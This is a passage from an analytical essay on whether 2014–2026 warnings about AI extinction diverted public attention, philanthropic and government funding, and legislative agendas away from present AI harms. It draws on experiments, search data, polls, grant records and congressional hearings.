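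People on the other side of the argument quickly used these results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The data don't fully support its title, since only the February experiment gives good evidence that one worry raises the other. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

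### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read for perhaps a minute or two, but the public heard about extinction for months in 2023. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

Another problem is that by February 2024 the control group had already lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the coverage of both, so the experiment measures only the effect of five more headlines. If the events of 2023 had already made everyone less concerned about bias, all four groups would have started from the same lower level, and comparing them would not reveal the drop.

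Rating scales also allow a participant to give both extinction and job loss nine out of ten without having to prioritize one over the other, whereas Calo's argument for distraction was that attention and money are finite. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in February and May, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

Finally, talk of extinction can distract institutions even if it doesn't change what individuals worry about. A Senate subcommittee that spends its few AI hearings on extinction has less time to examine discrimination, even if voters are as worried about discrimination as before. Surveys of individuals could not detect that loss.

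### Searches before and after the warnings

Search records help with the problem of brief exposure because they show what millions of people chose to look up over many months. In late 2023, an analyst used Google data from January 2022 onward to look for signs that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. The analyst, who works in AI governance, disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

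The difficulty is that a big AI story, such as the release of GPT-4, makes people search for everything connected with AI. Searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The analyst's causal model deals with this by including general interest in AI, which it assumes can influence both. In its simplest form the model is

Y = a + βX + γA + u

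where Y is search interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias, X is interest in existential risk from AI, A is interest in AI generally, a is a constant and u is everything else. The analyst measured each series in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the series usually varies. β is therefore the number of standard deviations by which Y changes when X rises by one standard deviation and A stays the same. A value of −0.3 would be enough to take a topic from a typical week to one that ranks at about the 38th percentile. For β to be the effect of X on Y, whatever else drives searches for existential risk must be unrelated to whatever else drives searches for the topic.

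The analyst estimated β for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with work on AI's present harms. For ten of them, the 95 percent range included zero. These are the other four:

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
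| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

The analyst treats copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention, although the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative. Searches for copyright are a poor test because most of them are not about AI.

Judging by the two increases, the warnings may have made some critics better known. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, and Bender had publicly attacked the pause letter. Journalists writing about the letter needed someone who disagreed with it, and readers could then look that person up. Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps in Twitter followers around the time of the warnings or just after. But someone who searches for Bender because she called the letter hype has not necessarily become interested in algorithmic bias.

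Searches for several present harms rose after the warnings. The analyst found that, compared with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings, search interest in the months afterward was higher by 0.5 standard deviations for algorithmic bias, 1.0 for AI ethics and 1.3 for copyright. Interest therefore didn't collapse, but the warnings may still have crowded out some of it, because it might have risen even more without them. The model implies that this happened with copyright.

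The analyst accepts that the model probably omits confounders. Most of the likely ones would hide crowding out. A Senate hearing, for example, might lead people to search for both extinction and algorithmic bias in the same week, and general searches for AI would capture only part of that increase. If the true effect of interest in extinction were −0.2 and such shared events added 0.2, the estimate would be zero.

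The analyst's own check also casts doubt on the method. Interest in existential risk should increase searches for people known for warning about it, and the estimate for the computer scientist Stuart Russell was +0.3. But it was only +0.1 each for Bostrom and for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *TIME* in March 2023 that AI development should be shut down, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. If the method barely detects this effect, which almost certainly exists, it could easily miss a small loss of interest in algorithmic bias.

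Public interest in extinction may also have been too low to displace other concerns for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Judging by these searches, those deaths did more to interest the public in regulating AI than the chief executives' warnings did.

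### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

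The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message about 3.3 times (15 × 4/18), alongside different messages. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Focus group participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they seldom saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

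The people who ran this test work in advocacy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors are at the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper argues that the public should be mobilised to demand AI regulation, and much of it explains why talk of extinction fails to do this. However, they believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. The test also used only three messages per theme, so a single message could strongly affect a theme's result. One badly received message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the overall score for mental health.

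Respondents had to choose between messages, so they couldn't call every one the most compelling, which avoids one shortcoming of the Zurich experiments. They mostly chose the harms closest to them. But every respondent saw messages from across the themes, so there was no group that hadn't heard about extinction. The test therefore shows that extinction ranks low in motivating people to act, but not whether hearing about it weakens the other messages. A low rank also doesn't mean that a message has no effect, because one of the 18 must come last even if all are persuasive.

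### Polls in 2026

Polls taken before the warnings of September 2026 ranked the risks in much the same order. In March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance. Only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The questions were about technology in general, so some respondents may have had nuclear weapons or social media in mind.

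Two surveys that asked about AI in particular had no question on extinction, but among nearer harms, privacy ranked above jobs in both. In April, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation. In June and July, 69 percent of the adults surveyed for Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, while 61 percent expected harm to children's safety online, 58 percent to jobs and 51 percent to the accuracy of online news.

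Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a different poll, a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, only about 2 percent did both. So roughly two-thirds of those who named AI did not think extinction was likely, and presumably had other reasons for caring about AI.

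Polling trends provide another rough test. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, 46 percent of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43 percent in a YouGov (2023) poll on 20 November, after the extinction statement and the British summit. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 percent for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. These polls therefore show no lasting rise in fear of extinction after the extinction statement.

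If fear of extinction had been crowding out worry about jobs, that worry should have grown as the fear faded. Gallup (2026) found that it did not grow in 2025, when 73 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, slightly down from 75 percent before. The figure then rose to 79 percent in 2026. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports an increase from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026 on a similar question from Pew Research Center.

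Fear of extinction had also grown by September 2026, but only in part of the population. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could hear the same chief executives, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. Worry about jobs and worry about extinction increased over roughly the same period, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of extinction had crowded out concern about present harms, although rapid progress in AI could have caused both increases.

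The September warnings reached the public. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for slower development. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent. This increase could be chance, because each poll had a margin of error of three points, which makes the margin on the difference about four points.

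Later that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. The difference between this and the 41 percent in YouGov's March poll can't be used to show the effect of the warnings, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that a technology will end the human race. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys about AI and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, but that the size of each group depended on the wording and the answer choices.

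Two other questions in the Quinnipiac poll are more useful. Less than three weeks after Amodei had warned about AI agents taking over the internet, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported almost the same share, 55 percent, for March. A month dominated by talk of catastrophe had not made people noticeably less worried about what AI would do to them personally.

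The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public concern. The experiments are consistent with a small effect and the search data with a somewhat larger one, but people continued to worry more about privacy, jobs and children than about extinction, despite the technologists' warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that, in surveys of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

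## Whether money followed the warnings

Funding is easier to trace than attention because a grant has a date, a size and a recipient. If the warnings led to funding, it should have come after them, and the evidence is stronger if it came from someone other than the person giving the warning. Grants for work on present harms should have fallen if the new funding crowded out that work.

### What Musk's $10 million bought

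Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, three months after he compared building AI to summoning a demon. The gift followed the warning, but because Musk made both, it mainly shows that he meant what he said. Other people may also have influenced him. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, writes that the many AI researchers who signed that month's open letter moved him to give. Kumar was writing for the institute, which had organised the letter and had a reason to credit it. CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, noted when it welcomed the gift that Musk was already one of its advisers.

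The local news site socalTECH reported the donation under the headline *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). The projects funded that July were much less dramatic. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, for work that included ways for AI systems to explain their decisions, methods for learning what people prefer, and a study of AI's effects on the economy. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that $136,000, about 2 percent of the total, went to a study of AI weapons, and $1.5 million to a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Bostrom's institute at Oxford was one of the centre's two partners, so some of the money went to the author whose book Musk had recommended the previous August. When Max Tegmark, president of the grant-making institute, announced the awards, he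 also made a version of the distraction argument, saying that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Musk's gift brought in another donor. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up to manage their giving, added $1,186,000. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million and required the institute to spread it evenly over three years. One-year projects could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so funding them would have left later money unspent. Open Philanthropy solved this problem with its grant, which paid for projects it thought the programme would otherwise have rejected, though it thought some of them would probably have found money elsewhere. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, helped review the applications six years before he co-founded Anthropic.

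Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, so it would probably have paid for some research of this kind without Musk. It also worried that more attention to the field might lead to counterproductive regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors wanted fear to produce new rules.

Donations to the Future of Life Institute did not surge after the warnings. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the institute's tax filings, lists contributions of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019. These total $12.8 million, most of which could be Musk's gift arriving in instalments. His 2017 warning to the state governors made no visible difference to contributions, which fell below $0.5 million in 2020.

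### The billion dollars promised to OpenAI

When Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, they announced commitments of $1 billion. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk argued for that figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless", and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. By OpenAI's account, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly 14 percent of the announced sum.

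OpenAI published those figures while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, but Musk's own testimony supports the first of them. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", although he had written in 2023 that he gave $100 million. Measuring the effect of the early warnings by total announced pledges would overstate it about sevenfold in this case.

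Commercial investment soon far exceeded the donations. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public (2026), about 340 times what Musk gave. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of uncontrolled AI, so the warnings of 2014 and 2015 may have done more to increase spending on building AI than on making it safe. This gives some support to critics who say AI companies gained from such warnings. But Microsoft agreed to the largest part of its investment, $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months before the extinction statement, so neither could have attracted that money.

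### Buterin's cryptocurrency

The largest gift in this history had little to do with any public warning. In 2021 contributions to the Future of Life Institute jumped to $670.5 million, nearly all of it from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, the creators of several joke currencies had sent him huge quantities of their tokens as a publicity stunt, and at their peak the tokens were worth about $13 billion. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good, encouraged him to sell a large part and donate the proceeds.

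The headline figure overstates what the Future of Life Institute could spend. Its tax filings record losses of about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, which would leave about $457 million. In 2022 it transferred $372.7 million to other charities, according to accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register.

Here the money came before the warning. The institute was small in 2020, and it published the pause letter less than two years after Buterin's gift. The letter's fame didn't bring in much money, at least at first. In 2023 the institute received $4.9 million in contributions, less than a third of what it spent that year, and its net assets fell from $11.6 million to $1.2 million.

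The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. Its *Financial Statements* for that year show $45.2 million coming from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes the institute's executive director. All other donors together gave about $37,000, so the spending did not depend on donations from an alarmed public. The institute's *Finances* page says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that endowment funds covered most of the year's costs, so the Lightcone money is probably his. The same page says he has no role in the institute's decisions. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, does have a role because he is one of its five directors.

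### Tallinn and Moskovitz

Jaan Tallinn has warned about AI for years, but the price of a cryptocurrency explains the size of his giving better than the news does. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge tied to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts the pledge for the final year at $42 million, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price in 2024, $2,100. He gave $51 million. The 2023 warnings might have influenced the extra $9 million, but he had set the formula for the rest in 2020.

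His 2025 grant round came to about $34 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About $15 million of that was for applications aimed at fairness, freedom or both. These are the fund's own labels, and "fairness" may not mean work on biased software. Still, they make it harder to assume that all the money from a donor who fears extinction goes toward preventing it.

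Moskovitz's money matters more now. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that in 2024 it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The timing of the funding fits poorly with the chief executives' warnings. Commitments doubled in 2025, the year Altman told senators that requiring approval for new models would be disastrous. In August 2026, the month before Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than in the whole of 2025. Earlier warnings may have had a delayed effect, but so may the rapid progress of AI. These donors had been funding this work since 2015, and that progress would have alarmed them even if no chief executive had mentioned it.

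Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Moskovitz supplied over $200 million of its giving in 2025, across all the causes it supports. Other funders have grown too. *AI safety funder bulletin* cites a 2025 figure of over $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. That is more than double the figure for the year before. Its author counted Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants but did not know the total of the unpublished ones. Most of these numbers come from the funders themselves, and adding them up risks counting the same dollar twice when one funder gives through another.

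Even the larger sums are small compared with what companies spend. Meta's capital spending in 2025, much of it on AI data centres, was about $72 billion, roughly 200 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

This money also might not otherwise have helped people harmed by today's AI. Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and preventing pandemics. If Moskovitz had never worried about AI, his money would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to audits of hiring software. Pandemic work does not appear to have lost funding to AI either, since biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

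### What governments paid

The British and American governments have spent less on their AI safety institutes than Coefficient Giving has committed to the field. Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March 2023, about a week before the pause letter, and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. The letter could have influenced the amount, but the plan for a taskforce predated it. Ministers initially wanted the taskforce to build up British AI and spread its use as well as make it safe. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, by which time it had about £66 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. A separate British research agency, ARIA, has set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

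Congress gave the American institute just $10 million for 2024. In October 2023, the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, awarded $10.9 million for work on safe machine learning. It had asked for proposals in February, before either of that year's letters, and Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for the programme. A donor's private commitment explains these grants better than a famous person's statement does.

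The British government continued to fund work on nearer-term AI problems after the extinction statement. Two weeks later, it announced £54 million for research on trustworthy AI, including £31 million for a group of universities working on responsible AI. Officials must have planned most of that before the statement, so the announcement is evidence against an immediate diversion of funds, but it is weak evidence about funding decisions in later years.

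### Grants to the critics

The Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR are useful test cases because both work on present harms and their founders publicly criticised the emphasis on extinction. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of both. The table gives their largest known grants up to late 2023.

| Recipient | Foundation | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years (August) |
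| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | None listed | $0.50 million over 2 years |
| DAIR | Ford | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years (August) |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00 million over 2 years | None listed |

If the foundations paid in equal yearly amounts, the League's income from them rose from about $0.11 million a year in 2022 to $0.81 million a year in late 2023. DAIR's two grants from 2021 were worth a combined $0.83 million a year, and its new one was worth $0.55 million a year. Ford had increased its support, but DAIR would have received less overall once the older grants expired, unless MacArthur renewed its support. A third group, AI for the People, received $0.35 million from MacArthur in 2023, up from $0.20 million two years earlier.

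These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the critics, but not a smaller loss. Foundations take months to approve a grant and may have begun work on the August awards before the pause letter. They might also have given even more in response to ChatGPT if nobody had been talking about extinction.

On 1 November 2023, the day the British safety summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, would put more than $200 million towards AI in the public interest, with much of the emphasis on present harms. The warnings may have encouraged this pledge by making AI an urgent issue and giving foundations that disliked the talk of extinction a reason to fund an alternative. The foundations set no timetable, so the pledge could amount to $40 million a year over five years or $20 million a year over ten. In October 2025 a partly overlapping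 group of ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, to a programme called Humanity AI. The foundations might have spent some of that money on AI anyway.

Funding for work on present harms therefore seems to have grown, but funding for work on catastrophic risk grew faster. No published record shows that the warnings led Ford, MacArthur or a similar donor to give less, and Moskovitz and the Ford Foundation have separate budgets.

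### Paying for reporters

Some donors have paid for journalism about AI as well as research. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms for several months. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute help fund it. Four of its fellows have worked at *Time*, and others at Bloomberg, NBC News, *The Verge* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

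The arrangement became controversial in autumn 2025, when a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who was paying the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. Tarbell says the fellows and their editors have complete control over what the fellows write. People at several of the newsrooms told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani found that some of the fellows' work was favourable to AI and some was critical of Anthropic.

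A funder can affect coverage by paying for more reporters on a subject, even if it never interferes with their articles. Tarbell's promise of independence is therefore a good answer to the charge of slanted stories, but a weaker one to the charge of agenda-setting. Tani gives no figure for the centre's budget, and nobody seems to have compared the fellows' choice of subjects with that of their colleagues. Tarbell opened in 2022, so it can't have been a response to the letters of 2023. Freethink argues that reporters who quote warnings about AI should say who pays for the speaker's work, and it would be sensible for reporters to disclose who pays for their own.

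The Future of Life Institute also buys publicity directly. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025, an eighth of its total spending and more than its payroll. It gave $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

### Money in the 2026 elections

In politics, the biggest early sums came from people who wanted less regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light federal rules over differing state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

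Many of these donors had taken public positions on AI, but their donations didn't always match them. Andreessen had called for fast development without new restrictions, and his firm funded candidates who might deliver it. Anthropic's donation was also consistent with Amodei's calls for legislation. Brockman had joined Altman in 2023 in saying that superintelligence would eventually need international inspection, but he later helped fund a committee fighting state regulation. The two positions could be consistent if he wanted rules only for far more powerful systems, and only from national governments.

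The two launch figures suggest that opponents of regulation had an advantage of at least five to one, but these figures only roughly indicate what each side spent. Commitments can go unpaid, as OpenAI's first billion did, and Public First Action is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. A committee can also spend heavily on advertisements that never mention AI, so its total budget may be much larger than what it spent trying to change minds about AI.

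## Whether governments took up the issue because technologists raised it

Officials can ignore donors and famous people, and they often have their own reasons for taking up an issue. Researchers have measured what draws American legislators' attention to AI, but only for the period before ChatGPT. For 2023 and 2026, the evidence consists of dates, guest lists and officials' own accounts of their decisions.

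### Washington before ChatGPT

Musk and Altman had both called AI a threat to human existence by early 2015, and the Obama administration considered the idea. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 AI documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and statistics they cited as reasons to act usually concerned the economy or competition with other countries. The documents often mentioned ethics but seldom proposed anything specific about it. The federal government knew about the first famous warnings but mostly worked on other issues for about five years after them.

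Schiff's 2024 study of tweets and *New York Times* articles asks who led whom between 2017 and 2019. Besides vector autoregression, Schiff used a model of what happens within a single week. For Congress and the public it is

Cₜ = bPₜ + nₜ

where Cₜ is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week t, Pₜ is the number of public tweets in the same week, and nₜ is everything that the public's tweets don't explain. Ordinary regression assumes that what is left over in one week is unrelated to what is left over in the next. That is false here, because interest in AI was growing and busy weeks tended to come together. Schiff therefore gave nₜ an equation of its own:

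nₜ − nₜ₋₁ = eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is a random shock in week t, and θ is the share of last week's shock that carries over. This ARIMA(0,1,1) model in effect estimates b from week-to-week changes, so Congress and the public can't appear linked merely because both were slowly becoming more interested in AI.

The table shows how much congressional tweeting rose, relative to its average, when public tweeting or *New York Times* coverage was one standard deviation higher.

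| Subject | Effect of the public | P | Effect of the *New York Times* | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 | +13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +3.7% | 0.736 |

Congress had much less effect on the public, about 2 percent for AI in general. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but had no special influence on ethics.

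The data can't show that the public had less influence on ethics than on innovation. The estimates for ethics and innovation are 0.26 and 0.46 extra congressional tweets a week, and their P values imply standard errors of about 0.18 and 0.19. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them, 0.20, has a standard error of √(0.18² + 0.19²), or about 0.26, which is larger than the difference. Something other than the public's tweets did interest Congress in ethics, though. The share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

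This evidence does not settle whether technologists put catastrophe on the policy agenda. The study has no frame for catastrophe and no separate series for technologists, and its data end three years before ChatGPT's release. A match within the same week also doesn't show who moved first. If Musk gave a speech on a Monday and both the public and Congress tweeted about it by Friday, the model would attribute Congress's attention to the public. Separating these influences would require daily counts of statements by technologists, the public, the press and Congress, with major product launches and incidents marked.

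### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

A field experiment avoids these problems because the researchers decide who hears what. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as an issue of either international competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to read more, registered for a webinar that December, or attended it.

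Stories raised engagement by 34 percent relative to the background message, and expert information raised it by 28 percent, a difference too small to show that either worked better. For example, if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background message, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties.

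Most legislators had probably never heard of the think tank that sent the emails, so a message about AI doesn't need a famous sender to interest them. That makes it easier to believe that an unknown employee such as Coxon could alarm Congress in 2026 with his story about quitting his job. But no email described a catastrophe or came from a famous person, so the experiment didn't test whether fame makes a warning more effective. Clicking a link also takes an office almost no effort. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, so the same emails might have less effect now that many states have AI laws.

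### From ChatGPT to the Senate's forums

In 2023 Congress began working on generative AI before the pause letter appeared. In January Representative Ted Lieu of California had ChatGPT write a resolution on regulating AI, which he then introduced. On 8 March, two weeks before the letter, committees in both chambers held hearings on AI, and Representative Nancy Mace opened hers with a statement that ChatGPT had written.

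Politicians in the United States and the European Union announced plans within four weeks of the pause letter. On 13 April Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said he was preparing a framework for AI law. His office said he had been consulting experts for months, and it cited China's new draft rules as a reason to hurry. Four days later, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act called for a global summit. They cited the letter and, though they thought parts of it alarmist, agreed with its main message that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". The letter clearly influenced their call for a summit, but it had less to do with their work on the Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier.

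On 4 May Vice President Harris met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft at the White House. On the evening of 15 May Altman spoke at a dinner for about 60 House members, hosted by Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Republican who later became Speaker. Altman testified the next morning. His testimony made an impression on Senator Dick Durbin, who said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, gave another reason to act, which was that Congress had failed to deal with social media in time and had to do better with AI. Regret over that failure could have led to the same hearing even if no one had warned of an AI catastrophe.

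In June Schumer announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he closed to the press and public. The guests at the opening forum on 13 September included Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Gates and Huang, along with union and civil rights leaders and Deborah Raji, a critic of the extinction statement. More than 60 senators came. Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Musk told reporters outside that AI was a risk to civilization. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who stayed away, called the event a giant cocktail party for big technology companies.

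Only one of the nine forums was mainly about catastrophe. Apart from the opening session, the others covered innovation, work, high-impact uses such as health and housing, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, and national security. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction pushed present harms off the Senate's agenda. The range of topics is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT had made senators interested in AI as a whole. After the forums, Schumer's group published a report in 2024, but ABC News notes that there was hardly any follow-up.

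### Bletchley Park

The British government changed its emphasis considerably between March and June 2023. Its policy paper of 29 March favoured light regulation and mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of an unlikely danger with a large impact. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and on 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

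About 150 people, including ministers or officials from 28 countries, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Four roundtables on the first day were about risks: the misuse of AI to threaten global safety, for example in biological or cyber attacks; unpredictable leaps in AI's abilities; loss of control over AI; and the effects of AI on society. The first three dealt with possible catastrophes, and only the fourth was broad enough to include elections, bias and inequality.

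The summit's guest list was more varied than its agenda. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk attended, but so did the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mainly on present harms. More than 100 organisations, including the federation of British trade unions, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Harris disagreed with the agenda in a speech in London on the first day, asking whether it was not existential for an elderly man when he lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

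Sunak had also chosen advisers who already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Matt Clifford, a startup investor, organised the summit with Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser. In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, in charge of the government's new AI taskforce. Two months earlier, Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce then recruited Bengio and the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its advisory board. These people were little known to British voters, but they had far more regular access to the government than Musk did.

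Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, which is funded by the technologist Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. If these fellows shaped the agenda, then Moskovitz's money mattered more than any technologist's public statements. But the Senate, where some of the fellows worked, devoted only one of its nine AI forums to catastrophe, so their presence did not decide what senators discussed.

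ChatGPT's popularity explains the Bletchley summit less well than it explains the Senate's forums. It gave Sunak a reason to hold a summit on AI, but it doesn't explain why three of the four risk roundtables were about catastrophe. The chief executives' visit, the extinction statement and Sunak's choice of advisers are more likely reasons for that.

### From Coxon's post to the Super Intelligence Force

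Ordinary members of Congress were the first to respond to the warning Coxon posted on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. The next day Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, and by Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action. According to Solender, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee on AI, while Lieu promoted his existing bill to require AI systems to have a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict Lieu's use of the alarm to promote a solution he already had.

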